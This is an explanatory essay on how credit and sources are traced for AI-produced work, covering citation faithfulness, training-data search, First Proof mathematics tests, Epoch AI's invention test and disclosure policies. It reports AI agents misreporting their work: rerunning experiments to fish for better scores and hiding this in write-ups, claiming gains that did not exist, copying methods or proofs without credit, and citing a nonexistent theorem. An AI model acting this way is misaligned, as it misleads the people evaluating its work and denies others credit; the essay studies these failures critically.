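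Size alone doesn't produce this ability. GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than any of the trained models, but its citation precision was 23.0% for Wikipedia and zero for the web pages and scientific papers. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers could restrict only their own models to titles that exist. Still, it is consistent with Miller's suggestion that a model can learn a result without being able to name the paper it came from.

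Even at the best precision in the table, two out of three citations are wrong. The collection was also tiny, at 390 million tokens. The training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are almost 12,000 times as large, and exercises in the same proportion would add about 32 trillion tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to selected reliable sources. A developer could do this more easily for published mathematics, but a forum reply like Dana's would probably not be selected.

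The document a model names from memory also doesn't always reveal where it learned a fact. It did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, because each fact belonged to exactly one document. But a fact about a famous building may appear in thousands of documents, and Huang and colleagues, who tested on Wikipedia and web pages, counted any title as correct if its document supported the claim.

### OLMoTrace: searching the training data

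Instead of changing how a model trains, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, search its training data for phrases that occur in its answer. This is possible for OLMo because the Allen Institute publishes everything the model trained on, a total of 3.2 billion documents. The search works as follows:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, extends each as far as it will go and drops any that lie inside a longer one. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
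2. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, using BM25, the method that did well in the PAN plagiarism competition.

The program measures how unusual a stretch of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Five common words that each make up one fiftieth of all text give a product of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Three rare words that each appear once in 100,000 words give 10⁻¹⁵, so the program selects the shorter, more unusual phrase.

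Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers prepare an index called a *suffix array*. It lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match starting at a particular word in an answer, the program looks up where the answer's text from that word onward would belong in the list. The longest match must be next to that place, because alphabetical order groups texts that begin the same way. Matching and retrieval take about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

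In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien with the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the search found the same words in a piece of *Hobbit* fan fiction. In another, OLMo solved a competition problem, and the search found a line of arithmetic from its solution in the training data. But a model that can do arithmetic would write that line anyway. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matching documents as causes of the answer or citations for it.

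Like other word matching, the search also misses reworded ideas. Suppose Dana wrote, "The parser hands back nothing when there's no end time, so test for that before you export," and the agent writes, "Events without an end time produce a null value, which the exporter must handle." These sentences mean nearly the same thing, but the longest phrase they share is "end time", which occurs in many other documents, so the search would be extremely unlikely to return Dana's reply.

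Code has the same problem when a model changes the names in it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than another method, HST, on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name splits a long match into short pieces that many other programs share. The similarity tools that Blanchard used for chardet avoid this by ignoring names, but they also fail when a function is restructured.

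*SemTrace* (2026) looks for traces of meaning instead, but someone has to add a signature to the document beforehand. In tests with reviews of papers from two machine-learning conferences, it distinguished protected reviews from unprotected ones almost perfectly. After a neutral paraphrase, it still recognised 68% of the protected reviews from one conference and 92% from the other, with no false alarms. The method could help a writer show that a model had access to their long draft. It is much less promising for a one-line diagnosis or a theorem, which have little room for a signature. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) objects to watermarks on similar grounds, because science gives credit for the result, "which has no wording to mark".

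### Support and actual use

Suppose the calendar agent already knows from training that the date parser returns an empty value. It writes this down, then notices that Dana's reply agrees and cites her. The citation helps readers check the statement, but it wrongly implies that the agent learned this from her. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced what the model wrote. The paper uses *post-rationalization* for cases where a model answers first and then looks for a document to cite.

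To test for this, they had Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, respond to questions using five retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from the answer into a different passage and asked again. If the model now cited that passage for the same statement, it had probably been matching words. Among the answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

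Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

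The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. If the scorer counts a citation anywhere in the answer, these passages have a citation rate of 100% before anyone changes them. Copying words into them lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the copied statement, they found a positive effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the effect was 9.1 to 14.8 points on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9 points on a set based on other web pages. These figures are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

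This test shows that a few words can change what a model cites, but it is indirect evidence of where the answer came from. Citing the passage is at least partly reasonable once it contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", and Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may be following its instruction to answer from the passages.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed the facts in the passages instead. If the passages say that a bridge opened in 1932, they might change the year to 1957 everywhere, including in the titles, and ask again. A model that still answers 1932 is relying on memory rather than on the passages. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. In four of the models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

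These rates depend on how believable the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century. Some of these answers may therefore reflect the model rejecting an implausible date, and it might have used the passage if the date had been true. The largest model in the Qwen series, with 14 billion parameters, gave the false date but objected to the source in about a quarter of cases. The test also covers only numbers, and all the models are small by current standards.

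People usually check citations by having a second model judge whether a passage supports a claim. The paper's most useful result is that this judge did no better than guessing at telling claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge even gave the claims from memory slightly higher support scores on average, although the edited passages contradicted them.

Abbas and colleagues also tested the two scores that make up SelfCite's reward, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Averaged over the six models, the necessity score reached 0.59 and the sufficiency score 0.67. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed number, reached 0.79. Even so, more than half of the claims that the researchers' own detector flagged had actually come from the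 passages.

It does so poorly because it mainly detects what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Similarly, if the agent already knew Dana's diagnosis, that wouldn't prove it had ignored her reply.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal calculation, to find out which components affect its citations. Looking inside the model is sensible because it can write the same sentence whether the fact came from a source in its context or from its training.

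Even if a model always named the source it used, not everyone would get proper credit. If OpenAI's model took the Mellin formula from a textbook, a faithful citation would name the textbook and not Cohn and Miller's paper, so the authors would still have to search for earlier work.

### Training agents to give credit

Developers train research agents to cite their sources. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes an agent that searches for sources and writes reports, trained with a reward that includes a citation score. A language model splits each report into claims. For a claim with citations, it gives 1 point if they fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't support it. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't. The reward combines these scores with citation precision and also checks that the agent retrieved the documents it cites. *DEEPRUBRIC*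 (2026) adapts this reward.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also rewards search agents for well-cited reasoning, but only in runs that reach the correct answer. This stops an agent from earning points for a well-cited wrong answer, but an agent that cites its sources perfectly and then makes a mistake gets no reward for its citations.

All these rewards would penalise an agent for stating a factual claim without evidence, but they might not penalise it for taking an idea without credit. Under *DEEPRUBRIC*'s rules, for example, a reasoning step needs no citation. An agent that wrote "we treat the responses as nodes in a graph" could get full marks for that sentence without mentioning Lin and colleagues' paper on uncertainty. Some systems do worse by adding citations after the text is written. *TinyScientist* (2025) uses a prompt that gives a model a finished section and a list of new papers,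 and tells it to cite them all, adding a sentence if no existing one is suitable. These citations can be correct, but they can't show what influenced the original text.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) comes closer to training a model to give credit. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on passages from published papers to search for the paper that the human author had cited, which raised its success rate by 10.4 percentage points. *ReCite* (2026) trains separate modules to decide where a text needs a citation, plan the search and check the result. Tools like these could have found Cohn and Miller's paper for OpenAI. But they learn from human citations, so they would also learn to leave out the people authors usually forget.

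No published method seems to train coding agents to credit the issue threads, commits or forum posts they use. Research on attribution in software mostly concerns credit for the AI. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), for instance, examined 14,300 commits, nearly all of which mentioned AI tools, and found that 31.0% of those mentions were explicit statements that an AI had generated or helped with the code. The study didn't examine whose ideas the AI had used.

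The usual reward for coding agents gives them no incentive to credit anyone. Suppose a developer trains the calendar agent by running it four times on the same bug. Two runs fix the bug and credit Dana, one fixes it without crediting her, and one fails. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, the runs score 1, 1, 1 and 0, averaging 0.75. A common training method compares each run's reward with this average, so it reinforces all three successful runs equally. The agent gets better at fixing bugs, but it earns no extra reward for crediting Dana.

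Rewards for research agents commonly have the same gap. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes typical rewards that check whether the final answer is correct and has the right format. In their main experiment, Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents developed from the Qwen model and trained in roughly this way. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one of the four sets of questions. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. However, the researchers gave every model the same passages and turned off search, so the agents might behave differently in their normal setting.

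A reward for giving credit would have to cover the agent's closing message as well as its code. Developers could apply SelfCite's calculation to the fix itself, comparing the probability of the new check with and without Dana's reply in the context. If her reply makes the check much more likely, the agent would get a bonus for naming her. This would take far less compute than rerunning the whole task a hundred times, but the results of Abbas and colleagues suggest that it would often be wrong about which source mattered. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses counterfactual training to improve models' own reports of whether they used outside information, though its experiments use sets of questions, not software tasks.

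Khan and Bhuyan propose a penalty during training. The developer would copy some of the agent's words into an unrelated passage and lower the reward if the agent switched its citation to that passage. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and an agent could learn to ignore copied phrases without becoming more honest about its real sources.

A bonus for naming people could also lead an agent to thank everyone in the thread, much as SelfCite's model learned to cite too much text. A penalty for using known fixes might do more harm if the developer detects them from the agent's own messages, because the agent could raise its reward by not mentioning the fixes it copied. The developer should therefore use the harness's log to check what the agent read, and reward the agent for reporting those sources accurately even when the task forbids using them.

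## Testing who produced a result: unpublished problems, autonomy ratings and disclosure

Rewarding an agent for naming its sources only works if someone can check which sources it used. Another approach is to give the agent a problem with no published solution, so it has nothing to copy. In 2026 a group of mathematicians did this in a series of tests called First Proof, and Epoch AI did something similar for machine learning.

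### Ten lemmas with encrypted answers

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that the contributors had answered every question, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had never posted the answers online or presented them in a talk. Most of the questions were lemmas, small results needed for a larger theorem. The team put encrypted answers on its website and released the readable versions about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any model. Because no readable answers were online, the models could also search the web. A SWE-bench agent can do this only if the harness blocks the known fix.

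Two of the answers were less private than the team thought. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof already existed for the ninth problem, and that an archived copy of a team member's website contained a sketch of the proof for the first. In the team's tests, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems but got only the ninth and tenth right. Their proof of the ninth may have depended on the existing one, but they failed on the first problem even though the sketch was online.

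The team had also typed its questions into commercial chatbots while choosing them. It turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. The team read OpenAI's terms as allowing the company to keep a chat longer after removing the user's identity. A similar possibility was later central to the Navier–Stokes dispute.

The main disagreement was about human help. The rules excluded any mathematical input from people, but participants ran their own systems and nobody verified what they did. OpenAI spent a week on the problems with an unreleased model, and its chief scientist said that six of its ten answers were probably correct. Experts soon found an error in one of the six, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company revised its count to at least five. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*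 describes the supervision as limited. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, a person chose the best of several attempts to submit.

Choosing the best attempt can be a large contribution. Suppose a model proves a lemma in one attempt out of ten. If it submits its first attempt, its chance of success is 10%. If it makes 20 attempts and an expert picks a correct one whenever there is one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. The model wrote every line of the proof in both cases, but in the second the expert had to recognise which proof was right.

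### The organisers run the tests themselves

The second batch removed most of this uncertainty. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. The organisers ran each system on their own cloud account, gave it 24 hours and allowed no further interaction. They required it to use publicly available models and to log its input, output and reasoning tokens. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed".

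While choosing the problems, the organisers used a service that kept none of the chats. Several models had failed on all ten problems chosen for the test, so the scores don't apply to research lemmas in general. The organisers also dropped two candidates because a model's answer or search had turned up published results that nearly settled them.

Thirty specialists then reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two specialists read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or not salvageable. The top two ratings counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

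A third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to twelve pages and penalties for wrong answers. The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the October scores.

| Batch | System | Main model | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 |
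| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 10 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

ProofCouncil had only nine answers in June because OpenAI's servers returned errors on the sixth problem. Siege, from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the October problems. The batches used different problems, so the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model is only a rough measure of progress. The cost of running OpenAI's entry fell from $117 in June to $36 in October, according to the press release from First Proof (2026).

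These results are good evidence that current models can prove research lemmas by themselves. The best example is ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 of the second batch, about an equation with random noise. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. It used a different approach from the human solution and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The model could not have copied the argument from the contributors, whose solution was unpublished, and the referees considered it new.

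### A new problem with a borrowed proof

Problem 2 turned out very differently. Richard Schwartz, who contributed it, had published a proof in 2025 that a paper Möbius band (a strip with a half twist and its ends joined) must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he replaced the smoothly bent paper with flat triangles that may stretch in certain ways. His published theorem doesn't cover this version, so a model couldn't simply quote it. Before the test, he predicted in writing that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument to the new version. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

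Three systems solved the problem, and all three translated Schwartz's argument. The first half of ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of his paper line by line. The solution reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels B, T, D and H, but didn't cite him. The UCLA system's solution also had his labels, and it cited two older works on the subject but not his paper. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" among the citations. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background for the second half of its proof, when it was the first half that relied on it.

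The labels are much better evidence of copying than the Mellin formula in OpenAI's sphere-packing proof, because there is no mathematical reason to call these four things B, T, D and H. ProofCouncil wrote its solution without human help, and although part of it was copied, the second half contained a new construction with six triangles that surprised the referees.

The referees said that such a paper would probably be rejected immediately if a human author submitted it. But First Proof's rules didn't allow them to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations, so all three solutions passed. Across the second batch, referees found missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. One of these, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 4, gave undue credit. It attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry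 Guth, and deduced the answer from it, but the paper contains no such theorem.

The separate attribution score in October revealed these faults in the results. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, but in seven from ProofCouncil, a harness that runs mostly on the same model. A harness can therefore improve attribution as well as mathematics, though ProofCouncil cost $1,888, about 50 times as much as Astra alone.

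### Epoch AI's invention test

Experts can check a proof line by line. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents instead had to invent something and show by experiment that it worked. Epoch AI asked them for a new way to train a language model after its initial training, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

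The main measure was the share of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method that the agent achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a score of 51.5 would count as 15%. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared equal training times and excluded gains outside the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the agent claimed that it had.

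Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so an agent that repeats a useless method often enough will eventually get a good score. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. The transcripts show that both agents knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

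The write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without saying how little they achieved, and barely acknowledged earlier work, though in some cases the models' reasoning showed that a method came from it. The same gap between reasoning and final answers appeared in the planted-hint experiments, but this was a research task that ran for thousands of GPU-hours. Epoch AI's researchers found the gap only by checking the submissions against the transcripts.

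The researchers then tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the study by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its account, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Its score would have looked like a large gain in inventiveness to anyone who read only the results. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. It presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little. Neither model matched the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. A test of invention needs to measure both knowing an idea and getting it to work, which are different skills.

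### Why these tests expire

A test like Epoch AI's is valid for a model only if the model's training data end before the answer becomes public. The first models Epoch AI tested met this condition, but by the time it finished the write-up, the best available models no longer did. The task can still measure whether a new model can implement SDPO, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could have invented SDPO.

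First Proof's problems expire even faster because the organisers publish the questions, answers, logs and referee reports as soon as grading ends. This lets outsiders check the verdicts, but the next test needs ten new problems. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year. The next batch is due in January 2027. Keeping the problems secret would make them last longer, but outsiders would have to trust whoever held them. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished problems, follows that approach. OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions.

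An old test can still be useful for a model trained before the answers appeared and run without web access. *Continual Graph Memory* describes such a run on the third batch after the organisers had released the solutions. The researchers removed the contributors' descriptions of the expected argument from the problems. But they ran their own system, and a second language model compared the system's conclusions with the published answers and did not check the proofs. A good score from this run is therefore weaker evidence than one from First Proof's referees.

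A test that uses unsolved problems doesn't need a secret answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five models $300 of compute per problem. A model had to write a proof or disproof that Lean could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Lean can check whether such a proof is correct, but not whether the solution is already in some old paper. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a controlled test can't rule this out.

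### What "open" means on the Erdős list

OpenAI ran into this problem in October 2025, when GPT-5 found solutions to ten Erdős problems in the literature and Kevin Weil presented the problems as previously unsolved. His announcement relied on Thomas Bloom's website, which labelled the problems "open". Bloom explained that the label only meant he didn't know of a published solution. Finding the papers he had missed was useful and might have taken a specialist days, but the credit for the solutions belonged to the papers' authors.

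A proper check means searching for the result itself, since an answer to an Erdős problem may appear as a side remark in a paper that never mentions Erdős. Someone has to restate the problem in other fields' terms, search for each version, and compare the conditions of any theorem that turns up with those of the problem. Asking specialists also helps. Models are now good at searching, as GPT-5 showed, but even a careful search can miss a source. The First Proof team were specialists who had tested their own questions with AI, and they still overlooked the existing proof for the ninth problem.

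For this reason the community's wiki groups AI results by what comparable work people know of, rather than simply marking them as new. If someone later finds comparable work for an entry that had none on record, the entry moves to the group for work found afterwards. *From Solvers to Research* counts about 80 results that had no comparable work on record when they appeared. People later found comparable work for about 24 of them, or roughly three in ten.

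The same thing happened with the 13 problems that DeepMind's Aletheia answered correctly. *From Solvers to Research* counts five of the answers as apparently new, while the paper by Feng and colleagues counts four, presumably because another earlier solution surfaced between versions. A claim of novelty should therefore state when and where someone last searched for earlier solutions.

Checking the literature can also measure success rates, provided that someone reports the failures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that its best agent resolved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Reporting only the nine solved problems would give a very different impression of the same result.

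### Rating autonomy and novelty separately

The Erdős announcement mixed up how much the model did with how new the result was. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Google DeepMind proposed rating these separately for results by Aletheia and other systems. The autonomy rating has three grades: mainly human work, human-AI collaboration, and essentially autonomous AI work. The other rating has five levels: negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough.

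DeepMind's researchers asked Aletheia to calculate *eigenweights*, certain constants from arithmetic geometry, for a whole class of cases. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia did everything from understanding the problem to the final calculations without human intervention. On DeepMind's scales this would be essentially autonomous, publishable research. Yet *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists only one author for the paper, the mathematician Tony Feng. Readers can learn from the autonomy rating who did the mathematics, since the author line only identifies who is responsible for the paper.

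Whether a result was produced "without human intervention" also depends on when the work is taken to begin. People chose the eigenweights question. On the scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers used AI agents, an AI at level 4 plans and carries out the work within goals that people set, while one at level 5, the highest level, also chooses the goals. Aletheia's result would be at level 4. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) also has a level 4, but there the person brings the idea, steers the agent during the project and confirms that the result is original. A "level 4" rating is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which scale it comes from.

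Several results from this section and the calendar example get different combinations of ratings:

| Result | Autonomy | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil, Problem 5 | Essentially autonomous; First Proof ran the test | A new argument |
| ProofCouncil, Problem 2 | Essentially autonomous; First Proof ran the test | Half follows Schwartz, half is new |
| OpenAI's February entry | Collaboration, to an unverified degree | Unrated, since experts were still checking the proofs |
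| The calendar fix | Essentially autonomous | Negligible, because Dana had already proposed it |

An agent can get the highest autonomy rating by copying without help, so two ratings are not enough to decide questions of credit. A reader also needs to know whose work the result rests on and whether the agent said so. First Proof's attribution score covers at least part of this.

### What an evaluator needs

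First Proof could rate autonomy with confidence because it ran the systems itself. When a company announces its own result, an evaluator has to reconstruct the process from records. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, say that these announcements usually omit failures, costs, human guidance and overlap with earlier literature. The records an evaluator needs can be short, and each is used to settle a particular question.

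| Record | What it would settle | A case where it mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every prompt, including suggestions by staff | How much people guided the agent | OpenAI's retry suggestions in February |
| Every problem tried and every failed attempt | How often the agent succeeds | OpenAI's October release |
| Who chose the attempt to publish, and how | Whether an expert recognised the right answer | OpenAI's "best of a few attempts" |
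| Dates of the run and of any earlier publication | Whether the agent could have found the answer | The archived sketch for First Proof's first problem |
| Model version and end of its training data | Whether the model could have learned the answer | GPT-6 Astra and SDPO |

The first and third records would have shown what OpenAI meant by "very little human input" on the Navier–Stokes problem. For the community round of its second batch, First Proof asked participants for a complete transcript and a record of the resources they used, which is a reasonable minimum for anyone who announces a result.

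Failures are the easiest of these records to leave out, since nobody outside the company knows what it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI did publish the number of attempts in October. Leech and colleagues report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, of which 372 were in the release. By OpenAI's count, 63% of those 372 were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 230 problems, or about 6% of those it tried. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws conjectures at random from a collection that mathematicians had published, so the company doesn't choose the problems.

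### How often mathematicians disclose AI use

Most papers don't come with any of these records, so readers depend on what the authors write about their methods. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, looked at every paper submitted to two sections of the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September 2026, one on classical analysis and one on representation theory. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, sorted the 152 papers by what they said about AI:

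| Statement | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

De Bie thinks 35% probably underestimates real use. The true share could be from 35%, if none of the papers without a statement used AI for mathematics, to 91%, if all of them did. Among the 67 papers with a statement, 79% reported mathematical use, but authors who used AI may be more likely to include one. The sample also covers only one week and two fields.

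He emailed the authors, and several of the 33 who replied promised to add a statement. He advises authors to name the models, say which sections, theorems or lemmas each one contributed to, and explain whether it explored ideas, proved results or reviewed the text. Authors who didn't use AI should say so too, because otherwise readers can't tell whether they worked without AI or just didn't mention it. He reports that the publisher Springer will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

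William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences to require detailed AI disclosures. In Kretschmer (2026), *On AI Disclosures*, he describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more papers than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. One got good marks from experts who had read its polished opening but not the later proofs, which had no substance. The people who submitted another admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether AI-written work could get past referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

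SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced consequences, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail. His experience supports a clearer rule, but it also supports the most practical objection to one, which is that a conference can't see who used AI, so a requirement mainly affects people who would have been honest anyway. If referees mark down papers that admit heavy AI use, authors also have a reason not to disclose it. A rule needs penalties for false statements, and referees need to judge the disclosed work on its merits.

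Several authors told De Bie that they refuse to name the model they used, much as some kernel developers objected to naming products in commit messages. This objection is weak in mathematics, because the model's version and training date help readers judge whether its training data could have included an earlier proof.

A more fundamental objection is that mathematicians have never had to explain how they found a proof, since readers can check it. This is true in principle, but referees at SODA had to read only the first ten pages, and Kretschmer's example shows what they can miss. If a paper states that a model wrote the proof of Lemma 7, referees know where to look. Checking a proof, even in full, also doesn't show who deserves credit for it.

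### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, another leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose a different remedy for its 2027 meeting. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee allows authors to use AI but limits each author to five submissions. Submissions appear publicly under their authors' names, and each must come with a video of one author explaining the work.

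The video gives some evidence that at least one author understands the paper. The SODA authors who had never read their submission would have had to study it first or risk embarrassing themselves under their own names. The rule also makes mass submission harder, because an agent can write a hundred papers overnight but a person still has to record each talk. The video isn't strong evidence of understanding, though, since an author could read out a model's script. Live questions, such as why a certain condition is necessary or which simpler approach fails, would be harder to prepare for.

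Neither a video nor an interview verifies who found the proof. Someone who has studied an AI's proof for a month may explain it better than another person explains a proof they discovered themselves. That doesn't defeat the committee's purpose, because the committee permits AI use and wants authors to understand what they submit. But the video doesn't document prompts, failed attempts or sources. An author could explain ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 well without having heard of Schwartz.
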